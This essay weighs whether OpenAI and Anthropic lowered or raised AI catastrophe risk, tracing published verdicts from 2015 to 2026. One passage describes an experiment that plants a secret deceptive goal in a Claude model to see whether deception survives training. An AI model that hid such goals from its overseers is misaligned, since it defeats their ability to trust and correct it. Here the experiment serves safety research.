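# How long before we can judge whether a safety-motivated AI lab did more good than harm

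## What is being judged when people ask whether a safety-motivated lab was good for the world?

A safety-motivated lab is a company or institute that builds frontier AI (the most capable systems of its day) and gives reducing AI's dangers as a main reason for existing. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, are examples. Their founders said they wanted advanced AI to turn out well and worried that it might not. But every such lab adds one more builder of the technology its founders fear. In July 2023 a Vox reporter asked whether Anthropic's work was making AI safer than it would otherwise be, or only making it more powerful and bringing catastrophe closer. People ask the same about OpenAI, and they disagree about both.

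### The two labs

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015. They named seven other founding engineers and scientists, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, and reported $1 billion in pledges from Altman, Musk, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and others. OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company with no need to earn a return. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that nobody could predict when human-level AI might come within reach, and that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. They said little else about danger, except that it was hard to imagine how much damage such AI could do "if built or used incorrectly". Researchers would publish papers and code and share any patents. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the statement that same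 day for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In Conn's copy the founders want AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", but the copy now on OpenAI's site omits the word "safely".

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. In December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving, and that he and a handful of colleagues planned a project that would probably focus less on product development and more on research. Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026) names the seven founders as Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Jack Clark. Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. That May, Anthropic (2021) announced $124 million from investors led by Jaan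 Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, for research into making large AI systems steerable, interpretable and robust. The plan included increasing capability from the start. Dario Amodei said the goal was research advances that would allow "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", which the company would then deploy for people's benefit. Former employees later told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Altman and Dario Amodei did not get on. Neither company hinted at these reasons in its announcements.

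### The sign

"Good for the world" is too vague to argue about. A more precise question is whether the lab raised or lowered the probability of an AI catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, relative to a baseline in which nobody founded the lab.

effect of the lab = risk in the baseline − risk in the actual world

The lab's sign is positive if the lab lowered the risk of catastrophe and negative if it raised it. In a made-up example, if the risk would have been 10 percent without the lab and is 9 percent with it, the lab lowered the risk by one percentage point and its sign is positive. The sign leaves out any good the lab does that is unrelated to catastrophe, such as speeding up medicine, which a full accounting would include.

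Statisticians define causal effects in much the same way. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) defines the effect of a treatment on a unit as the unit's response under the treatment minus its response under an alternative. (For a lab, the subtraction is reversed because less risk is better.) Nobody can observe both responses in the same unit, which Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Medical researchers get around this by treating some patients, leaving others untreated and comparing the averages. We can't do the same for a lab such as OpenAI, because we have no world without it to compare with ours.

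The baseline for judging a lab is what would have happened without it. Advanced AI would still be developed, and the lab's founders and researchers would have worked somewhere else. Without Anthropic, for example, the Amodeis and their colleagues might still be at OpenAI, arguing about safety from the inside. Two people can agree on every fact about a lab and still disagree about whether it did more good than harm because they picture different baselines. One lab's baseline can also affect how we judge another. Anthropic's founders all worked at OpenAI, and if they would never have started a company together without having worked there, then Anthropic's effects, good or bad, also count as effects of OpenAI.

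A good safety record therefore doesn't show that a lab did more good than harm, because it covers only what the lab's own systems did. Suppose a lab goes ten years without an accident, but its founding frightened two careless rivals into starting early, which raised the risk from 10 percent to 12. The lab's net effect was to add two percentage points of risk, despite its spotless record. Conversely, a lab with an ugly record might have done more good than harm if somebody worse would otherwise have taken its place.

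### Four questions that people run together

Arguments about these labs often slide between questions that need different evidence:

1. Was founding the lab good? The answer is a founding verdict, and it depends on the baseline.
2. Does the lab behave well now? The answer is a conduct verdict, which takes the lab's existence for granted and holds it to some standard.
3. Is it better than its rivals?
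4. Should a person who worries about AI work there?

The answers can differ widely even for a single lab. In a hypothetical case, founding the lab was bad because it set off a bidding war for researchers and brought dangerous systems two years closer. The lab now tests its models and publishes the results, but it has dropped a promise to pause when the tests look alarming, so its conduct is middling at best. It is still better than its rivals, which hardly test at all. A security engineer who could stop thieves from copying its models should perhaps take a job there, because the lab will exist either way and a stolen model would make things worse.

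Evidence usually bears on only one or two of these four questions, but people use it to answer all of them. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. Anthropic came first with an overall grade of C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). No company got more than a C- on existential safety. People can cite these grades to argue that Anthropic is the best of the group or that its conduct is inadequate. The grades don't help us judge whether founding Anthropic was good for the world, because grading existing companies didn't require the experts to consider what the industry would look like without one of them.

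80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, gives the fullest treatment of the jobs question in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). It holds that a person can do work that reduces risk, such as alignment research or information security, even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall. It also thinks the overwhelming majority of roles at these companies mainly speed up AI development. Whether to take a job therefore depends at least as much on the role as on the company, and an outsider can infer little from one employee's good reasons for working there about whether the company does more good than harm.

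Deciding whether a lab should have been founded does not settle whether it should close now. Closing it would not recreate the world that would have existed without it, because the rivals it provoked would carry on, its published methods would stay public, and its staff would take their skills elsewhere. Someone can consistently believe that nobody should have founded the lab and that closing it now would do harm.

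### Channels

A lab changes the risk by several routes, or channels, and most of them can run in either direction.

- Race and speed: a new competitor can push everyone to move faster, which leaves less time to make AI safe. 80,000 Hours treats this as the main objection to working at such companies, but also notes that slower progress now could mean a more sudden jump later, once more computing power has piled up.
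- Safety research: Kaplan told Vox that the lack of experiments on frontier models was holding safety research back badly, and a lab that builds such models can run the experiments. Some of the results also make AI more useful, and so speed it up.
- Industry norms: Dario Amodei has said, in an interview that Financial Express quotes, that he hopes Anthropic's existence makes other organisations "more like us". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, which ties safeguards to the capabilities of its models, does seem to have prompted similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Retreats may spread in the same way, and the experts behind the Future of Life Institute index found that all three companies, and Meta, had since weakened or voided pledges to pause.
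- Laws: a lab can lobby for rules that reduce risk, or against them, and legislators may listen harder to people who build the technology.
- Talent and money: a lab that people trust can attract researchers and investors who would otherwise have stayed out of AI, or take them from less careful rivals. The sums are large. Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion by July 2023, and its first day of stock trading in November 2026 ended with a market value of about $1.75 trillion.
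- A leading position at a decisive moment: a lab that is ahead when AI becomes dangerous can spend its lead on caution, or use its systems to help defend everyone else.

Dario Amodei described something like that last idea on the day of the stock listing. In remarks reported in WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, he compared AI that helps to build AI to a car that can suddenly do 200 miles an hour instead of 60. He said Anthropic would drive at perhaps 90 and use the surplus to build the model properly. Anthropic would still be speeding up under this plan, and the same article cites an outside evaluation that found it was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Whether such a lead improves safety depends on how much of it the lab gives up.

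The channels do not add up neatly, because one piece of work can act through two of them. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Most researchers count it as a safety technique, but it also arguably sped up the whole field by making models more useful. Anthropic's case for its own existence also involves both effects. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so somebody who puts safety first has to have such models. The same essay conceded that research with this motive could hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, and called the trade-off difficult.

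How much each channel matters also depends on how hard alignment is, that is, how hard it is to make very capable AI reliably act as its makers intend. Anthropic sketched three cases. If alignment is easy, catastrophic failures are unlikely whatever Anthropic does, and much less is at stake in its work. If it is hard but solvable, safety research could decide the outcome. If it is practically impossible, Anthropic saw its job as gathering the evidence and warning the world, so that institutions could stop anyone from building dangerous systems. In that last case, a lab that had mostly made AI faster and more profitable would look very bad, however good its research. Nobody yet knows which case is true, and Anthropic warned that the worst case could look like the best until very powerful systems exist.

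### Judging the decision and judging the result

If a lab turns out to have done more harm than good, its founders did not necessarily choose badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism (the view that consequences decide what is right) gives an example. Alice buys a bus ticket for a runaway teenager who wants to go home, but the bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. Buying the ticket was a disaster when judged ex post, by what in fact followed, but kind and sensible when judged ex ante, by what anyone could have known at the time. Philosophers disagree about which judgment determines whether Alice acted wrongly, and some say that she did but deserves no blame.

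A lab founded with good intentions can still be judged unfavourably ex ante if its founders could easily have foreseen the harm. In another case from the same entry, Bob is not paying attention and feeds his children a rotten hamburger. He does not foresee that they will fall ill, but he easily could have. Founders who sincerely expected no race would be in Bob's position if a race was easy to foresee in 2015 or 2021, which depends on what was known in those years.

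The two kinds of judgment should also respond differently to news. An ex post verdict on OpenAI should change whenever OpenAI does something that matters. An ex ante verdict should change only if the news reveals something about what people knew, or could have found out, when they made the decision. Old emails can reveal this, but a product launch usually cannot. Ex post judgment still needs a baseline, though. Alice's case is easy because everybody can see that the teenager would have lived without the ticket, whereas no one can observe what the world would have been like without OpenAI, even afterwards.

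An ex post verdict also depends on when "afterwards" begins. Most of the worry concerns transformative AI, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, complained that most readers imagine something far too small. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war. AI had not changed the world that much by the end of 2026. Any ex post verdict on either lab so far therefore rests on early consequences, such as the money it raised and the research it published, and on a forecast of the rest.

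## How have verdicts on OpenAI's founding changed since 2015?

Some people attacked the founders' plan within weeks of OpenAI's launch in 2015, and since then opinion has changed mostly about how OpenAI behaves. So the familiar story that people who worry about AI welcomed OpenAI at first and later came to regret it is about half right. A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, told roughly that story. It said that until recently one might have called OpenAI clearly good for humanity's chances, since it took safety seriously and employed many top safety researchers, but that many of those researchers had then walked out.

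### The argument over openness

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was working on AI risk long before OpenAI existed, welcomed the new lab. On launch day, MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015) called it the biggest news of a momentous month. The author, who had been talking with Altman and Brockman, expressed optimism that OpenAI would produce promising alignment research alongside its work on capabilities. In November 2021 the author struck out the sentence expressing that optimism as potentially misleading, recalling that they had felt some cautious optimism in 2015 and a good deal of pessimism, but had published only the optimism.

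That same month, the blogger Scott Alexander criticized the founders' plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He was responding to an interview in which Altman promised that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. Altman reasoned that most people are good, so if many people had AIs, they would keep the occasional bad actor in check, whereas nothing could stop a single owner with a vastly stronger AI.

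Alexander pictured a race instead. One team knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and kill everyone, so it takes as long as it needs to test its system. The other team doesn't worry about this and only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves years, so the careless team wins unless nearly all the best researchers join the careful one. Even having those researchers doesn't help if the careful team publishes its work as it goes, because the careless team can download it and switch it on.

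Alexander named the two assumptions this argument needs. One is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly animal level to far beyond human level too fast for anyone to react. The other is that powerful AI is hard to control. He granted that if progress is slow and control is easy, openness does some good by keeping any one owner from becoming too powerful. But he couldn't find a version of the monopoly danger bad enough to weigh against extinction. People had once feared that Microsoft would dominate everything, and then Apple and Google overtook it.

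He was less sure of his conclusion than he sounded. Several of OpenAI's backers had read the same work on AI risk as he had, and he hoped they knew something he didn't. People in the field had also given him the impression that a race among careless teams was already intensifying, which made OpenAI look like a desperate gamble by the careful side. The faster others were already racing, the less OpenAI's arrival could speed up the race.

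Most of Alexander's case was against publishing, so it applied less as OpenAI became more secretive. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, then released it in stages over the following months, as Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. By 2021 a commenter in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a debate on the forum LessWrong, was complaining that the lab no longer released anything to the public except marketing.

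### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the lab's safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It wanted to be close to one of the few companies that were both trying to build transformative AI and doing research at the frontier. It could confidently name only two, OpenAI and the London lab DeepMind. It thought that if transformative AI came within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that only studied the risks.

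None of this was a verdict on whether OpenAI should have been founded. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, but still thought the approach could prove to be a promising strategy or the opposite. It was buying influence over an existing lab, and someone who wished OpenAI had never been founded could have done the same. Unusually, it also said in advance how it would judge the result. After three years, it would ask whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. The second question left open the possibility that OpenAI was not yet a positive force in 2017.

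The people making this judgment had close ties to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The blogger Ben Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), thought the money was making the problem worse. He argued that if OpenAI's research leads towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), a second strong lab makes an arms race with DeepMind more likely, and publishing the results brings in more competitors. If it doesn't, OpenAI draws money, talent and attention away from people working on the real problem. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than its recent grants to MIRI and three other safety organisations combined, and Hoffman cared even more about the share of Karnofsky's time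 that would go to OpenAI.

Hoffman thought the second possibility more likely. A decade of increasingly capable language models has made the first seem more accurate, so his verdict now depends on his argument about the race. He believed DeepMind could have slowed down and checked its work if it had kept a comfortable lead. That was never tested, because the lead didn't last.

Despite his blunt title, Hoffman wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if his opinion changed a lot. He also wrote that he had talked to many people who worried about AI risk. They often tried to construct the best case for OpenAI, but he had found nobody willing to say, as their own opinion, that OpenAI as conceived was a good idea.

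### The departures of 2021

Paul Christiano left OpenAI around the same time as Anthropic's founders, and outsiders did not know why so many people were leaving at once. Until then, OpenAI's defenders could point to the safety researchers it employed, but most of the best-known ones had now left.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, gave the harshest verdict that year. He wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that everything else the people involved did with their lives was a rounding error next to their part in this harm. He was concerned about a race to build advanced AI, and thought the launch had destroyed a spirit of cooperation that was forming among people who worked on it. The departures don't explain this verdict, which was about the launch six years earlier and came up in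 an argument about the social status of billionaires, including Elon Musk.

People on LessWrong argued over whether he was right. One commenter in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* described three ways OpenAI might have done harm. It had spread the idea that labs should share their research with everyone, which would make it harder to slow down later. It had added a second leading lab, so there were two to coordinate instead of one. And by publishing its findings on scaling up language models, it had shown other companies that such models could make money. The same commenter admitted that much of this would probably have happened eventually anyway, and that if a race was inevitable, founding OpenAI "maybe wasn't a bad thing after all".

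Others doubted that there had been much cooperation to destroy. One pointed out that OpenAI had fewer resources than DeepMind, so if DeepMind had built a model like GPT-3 first, the world would have had less time between seeing what such systems could do and getting far stronger ones. Another thought it was clearly good to have one organisation that was both committed to safety and advancing the technology, since safety researchers who never build anything can lose touch with reality. The disagreement was mostly about what would have happened without OpenAI, rather than what it had done.

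The Effective Altruism Forum post appeared around the same time. Its author asked readers who weren't yet alarmed about OpenAI at what point they would be, and suggested what alarmed people might do, such as no longer recommending jobs at OpenAI outside safety. It was a good question because most people who held a view of OpenAI had never said what would change it, though Open Philanthropy had written down a test in 2017.

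### Was the grant a mistake?

By January 2023, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, many people on Twitter were asking whether the $30 million grant to OpenAI had done more good than harm. Patel raised the question with Karnofsky in the podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. Karnofsky agreed that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force. He said it had done some good things, set important precedents, and probably cared more about the dangers than the company that would otherwise have been doing similar work. He called the matter "highly debatable". He also judged the grant separately from the lab, since much of its purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. By this time he had married Daniela Amodei and given up his seat on OpenAI's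 board, citing a potential conflict of interest because she had helped to launch Anthropic.

Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune Open Philanthropy gives away, put the chance that OpenAI would never have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%". After looking back at messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he thought that without the money OpenAI would most likely have gone to investors and created its for-profit company somewhat before 2019, when it did both. He hoped that taking part had slowed things down.

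A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, the thread Moskovitz was answering, replied that the grant could have mattered without being essential. The commenter argued that frontier research is partly luck, like drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1 percent chance of a winner each time. On those made-up figures, a lab that can afford only 30 draws has a 26 percent chance of at least one winner, and another $30 million raises this to 45 percent. A lab with $1 billion is almost certain to win anyway, so the extra $30 million adds almost nothing. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, although a pledge doesn't guarantee payment. Moskovitz rejected the comparison altogether. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, and had watched investors keep funding it based on a good story and modest milestones.

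The most favourable verdict came in July 2023 from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Replying to Remmelt's *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023), he called the grant to OpenAI "quite likely the best grant" Open Philanthropy had made, judged by the good it did that would not have happened otherwise. He said the board seat had made it easier to influence OpenAI, and he thought this influence had led to more emphasis on alignment, among other things. He said that if the money made the race 0.001 percent faster and OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment, it would be an amazingly good trade.

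Nick Laing disagreed with Greenblatt. He felt instinctively that speeding up the race by 0.1 percent would do more harm than that extra focus would do good, but said a decent counterargument could change his mind. Neither of them could measure either effect. Greenblatt also guessed that people with safety motives who worked at OpenAI had brought advanced AI closer by six months to three years. He didn't attribute most of this to the grant, and he still thought it was probably good on balance that such people worked there. Laing thought worse of the grant because of the same estimate.

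Another commenter thought the question was already settled, at least on the face of it, because OpenAI had just promised 20 percent of its computing power to alignment over four years. Will Aldred pointed out in November that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's supply grew at that rate for four years, it would be about 300 times larger, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than a tenth of one percent of the total. OpenAI seems not to have kept even this smaller promise. Nolan reports that half a dozen people familiar with the alignment team told Fortune in May 2024 that OpenAI had never given it the 20 percent.

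### From the firing to the exodus

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. The next day, a forum commenter wrote that backing Altman in exchange for a board seat still seemed like a good bet "as of 5:36pm PST", but feared that he might return and remove the directors who cared about safety. Altman returned within days, and three directors who focused on the safety of very advanced AI lost their seats. In the *Sam Altman Open AI discussion thread*, someone asked how much of the approach people still endorsed, from the initial backing to firing him without warning.

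Critics later took the failed firing of Altman as proof that Open Philanthropy had bought very little. A defender answered that prediction markets had given Altman a real chance of staying out, and that if he had, nobody would call the board seat worthless. This is a fair defense of the decision to buy the seat, but it doesn't change what the seat achieved.

A week after the firing, OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam published an account of how his own view had changed in the opposite direction. In 2019 he had strongly opposed selling AI products, and as late as 2020 he told Altman in front of colleagues that releasing something was a terrible idea. He now believed that the public releases had taught the world an enormous amount about safety and had obviously done more good than harm, because they let everyone see what was coming and argue about it. He judged Altman's record on safety to be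 far from perfect but much better than the likeliest alternatives. Achiam disclosed that he stood to gain financially from working at OpenAI, and he had just signed a letter asking for Altman's return, but his opinion had changed a great deal and he could explain why.

In 2024 the news was mostly about people leaving. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the superintelligence alignment team, resigned in May, and Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a count by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that April. By his count, about 16 were left of the roughly 30 people who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work. He described the departures as people individually giving up. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety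 record.

Goldman notes that the prominent researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun regarded the fear of catastrophe as overhyped. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero will think OpenAI can hardly have changed it, and so has no reason to judge the founding by the departures.

In March 2025, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised how the company described its own past. According to Nolan, OpenAI had published a post suggesting that it had been too cautious about GPT-2 because it expected AGI to arrive in one sudden leap. Brundage, who had taken part in the decision about GPT-2, replied that none of the caution rested on that assumption. He was more worried that the post was setting a standard under which the company keeps shipping unless people with concerns produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this a very dangerous mentality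 for advanced AI.

### Restructuring and pauses

OpenAI's founders had emphasized that it was a nonprofit, but by late 2024 the company wanted to free its business from the nonprofit's control. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, argued on Rob Wiblin's 80,000 Hours podcast that the nonprofit mattered because its position inside a company building AI let it make sure the work was safe, and that it would be hard for any sum of money to make up for losing that position. Under the restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025, the nonprofit kept formal control and committed $25 billion to work such as medical research. Improve the News' *Yudkowsky Critiques OpenAI's Stated Goals*, a digest of opposing opinions, lists this commitment among the optimists' reasons to trust the company. It is unclear how much control the nonprofit has in practice, because when its board fired Altman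 in 2023, he was back as chief executive within days.

One critic of the grant argued in 2024 that the founders could have foreseen the drift towards profit, since companies rarely turn down huge profits. Someone replied that the way to check is to look for people who predicted it at the time. Alexander and Hoffman both objected early and in detail to publishing, racing and the diversion of effort, but neither predicted that the nonprofit would turn commercial. That counts a little in the founders' favour on this point, but it doesn't answer the two critics' objections.

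OpenAI's actions in 2026 supported the opposite view. It paused training that year, and in November it proposed limits on how capable AI should become. The pause is better evidence of caution, because a lab that pauses loses time to its rivals, while a proposal has little effect on the lab until others accept it. Both are mainly evidence about OpenAI's conduct. They would support the case for founding it if another lab in its place would have kept going. Someone who blames OpenAI for the race can answer that without it there might have been less need to pause.

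### Did the verdicts flip?

The table sorts the main verdicts by what each person was judging.

| Date | Who | What they judged | What it turned on | How sure they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Alexander | The founding, as an open lab | Publishing to careless rivals | Against, but hoped to be wrong |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | The grant | Influence inside a leading lab | A bet, with a review after three years |
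| 2017 | Hoffman | The founding | Racing, publishing, diverted effort | Firmly against, but open to changing |
| 2021 | Yudkowsky | The founding | Lost cooperation | Against, with no visible doubt |
| January 2023 | Karnofsky | The founding and the grant | A worse company in its place; influence | "Highly debatable" |
| July 2023 | Greenblatt | The grant | Influence on alignment work | "Quite likely" very good |
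| November 2023 | Achiam | Conduct | Public awareness | Favourable and confident |
| August 2024 | Kokotajlo | Conduct | Loss of safety staff | Unfavourable and confident |
| March 2025 | Brundage | Conduct | Standards for releasing models | Unfavourable on this point |

All the verdicts on OpenAI's founding date from January 2023 or earlier, while those from November 2023 onwards all concern its conduct. Much of the apparent swing in opinion comes from this change in what people were judging.

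Achiam is the clearest case of a person changing his mind, and he became more favourable. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and left disillusioned, describing the company's opposition to a Californian safety bill as a betrayal of the plan as it had stood when he joined. Yet he told Goldman that he had probably made a positive difference and that he regretted only not leaving earlier. Leike also complained about what OpenAI had become in recent years. None of the three said he had reversed his view of whether founding OpenAI was good. Musk, who co-chaired the lab at its launch and later sued it, also objects largely to what it became.

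Yudkowsky apparently never changed his mind. A commenter in *What just happened*, a LessWrong discussion of the history of alignment, recalls him saying "did my crying in 2015" in an interview, and presumes he meant the period after OpenAI's founding. Alexander also stayed sceptical, but his reason changed. In 2015 he feared that OpenAI would give too much away. By 2023 he doubted that it would keep its word, and compared its statement about preparing for AGI to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

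Much of the apparent flip in opinion comes from changes in who was speaking, so the public mood could have soured without many people changing their minds. In 2015 the public heard MIRI's optimism but not its pessimism. Hoffman's conversations suggest that private doubt was common in 2017, when OpenAI was receiving Open Philanthropy's largest grant. In 2021 people on LessWrong were still arguing about whether to discuss OpenAI's effects in public. One feared a culture war, and another had only recently stopped trusting that wiser people were handling the matter privately. A former employee who had left for DeepMind wrote that people with inside experience and a bad impression of OpenAI felt constrained and conflicted about saying so. Some of them had signed agreements not to criticise the company. Those agreements became a public scandal in 2024, the same year that employees of AI companies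 signed an open letter asking for a right to warn people about dangers (discussed in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*).

It's hard to say how much of the change this explains. People seldom announce that they have changed their minds, and those who changed them quietly left no record. Nearly all the verdicts here also come from one small circle, whose members read, funded, employed and sometimes married one another.

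### How long the verdicts lasted

Arguments that rested on a particular fact about OpenAI did not hold for long. The commenter who thought the board seat still looked like a good bet had good reason to think so for only about four days. The promise of computing power served as evidence of success for ten months, from July 2023 until reports that OpenAI had not kept it. The founders' arguments lasted somewhat longer. Altman's assurance that everything would be available to everyone held for a little over three years, from December 2015 to February 2019, and his point that OpenAI was not a for-profit company also failed in 2019. The influence that Open Philanthropy bought in 2017 lasted beyond Karnofsky's departure from the board, but it was largely gone by the end of November 2023, after less than seven years.

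Verdicts about OpenAI's effect on the AI race have lasted longest. Hoffman's claim that a second leading lab made an arms race more likely is as arguable now as it was in 2017, and so is Karnofsky's reply that a less careful company would have filled the gap. Yudkowsky seems to have held his view for at least six years without needing to revise it. These verdicts have lasted partly because they depend on what other companies would have done without OpenAI, so hardly anything OpenAI does could refute them.

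## How have verdicts on Anthropic's founding changed since 2021?

OpenAI had critics within weeks of its launch. Anthropic met less resistance from people who worry about AI, partly because so many of them went to work there. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism, Nolan reports, and it had a safety team before it had a product. By the end of 2026, some prominent members of that community were calling the company a danger to everyone. Nearly all of them were judging what it was doing at the time. Few people have said publicly whether Anthropic should have been founded, and they disagree with one another.

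### A lab that would stay behind

People who took a job at Anthropic or bought its shares didn't necessarily expect the company to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because recruits get a salary and investors hope for a profit. What early supporters expected the company to do is better evidence of their verdict. Several believed that Anthropic would build models good enough for serious safety research and leave it to others to push the frontier.

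Anthropic's early behaviour fitted this picture. It trained the first version of Claude, its chatbot, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In its *Core views* in March 2023, Anthropic said it had begun to offer Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

Giving up a head start like that was probably a large sacrifice, which makes it decent evidence that the founders meant what they said. It is weaker evidence that founding Anthropic did good. If nobody had founded Anthropic, there would have been no Claude to hold back, so the restraint mostly avoided a harm that Anthropic itself would have caused, unless the same people would have built the same chatbot at OpenAI and released it sooner. The restraint also didn't prevent the public race, which began within a year.

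Supporters expected Anthropic's research to justify the company. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes one such project from July 2023. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, planned to give a version of Claude a stated goal, such as answering helpfully, and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He would then apply the standard training on human feedback and see whether the deception survived. Jared Kaplan warned him not to assume the result, since training might remove the deception. The experiment needs a model capable enough to deceive somebody, so it supports the argument for having a frontier model, though it doesn't require selling one.

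Anthropic's commercial releases led to a dispute about what it had promised. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from talking to Dario Amodei believing that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, got the same impression from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022. As Branwen recalled it, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research, but release only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to go first. The first two versions of Claude were consistent with this. Then in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said was ahead of the competition. Some employees replied that Anthropic had never explicitly committed to holding back, and that doing so had only been a priority that made sense at the time.

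The argument is about private conversations, so outsiders can't tell whether Amodei changed his mind, spoke loosely, or let people believe something convenient. The answer matters a great deal for how far to trust him, but for judging the founding, the change of plan matters more than who was at fault. Someone who approved in 2021 of a lab that would follow the frontier approved of a different project from the one that existed by 2024. They can withdraw that approval without having been wrong about the original idea.

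### A policy that people took for a promise

Anthropic gave its supporters something more concrete to cite in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3, left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, and committed to pausing if it couldn't get the safeguards ready in time.

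A lab is much easier to defend if it will stop when things get dangerous. But Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's commitment to pause had exceptions. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, set a much lower bar, letting Anthropic relax its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. With so many companies building frontier models, at least one was quite likely to be less careful. Many people still kept treating the pause as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

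The first well-publicised retreat came in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic was treating the model as ASL-3 but had not yet defined ASL-4, which it had promised in 2023 to do by that point. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After publication, Anthropic added that it had defined the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was approaching ASL-4, and that these were still missing.

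The same release also gave Anthropic's defenders some support. The company had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection, but it couldn't rule that out, so it turned on the safeguards as a precaution. Obsolete itself thought Anthropic was following through on most of its commitments. The release was fairly encouraging about Anthropic's willingness to accept the burden of safeguards under uncertainty, but it gave reason to worry about whether the company's promises would last.

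### Carlsmith's assessment

The most careful favourable verdict on Anthropic's existence came in November 2025 from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy working on the risks of advanced AI. He was about to join Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He thought the company was net positive in expectation, meaning that its possible benefits outweighed its possible harms once he weighted each by its probability, but he was less sure of this than he would have liked.

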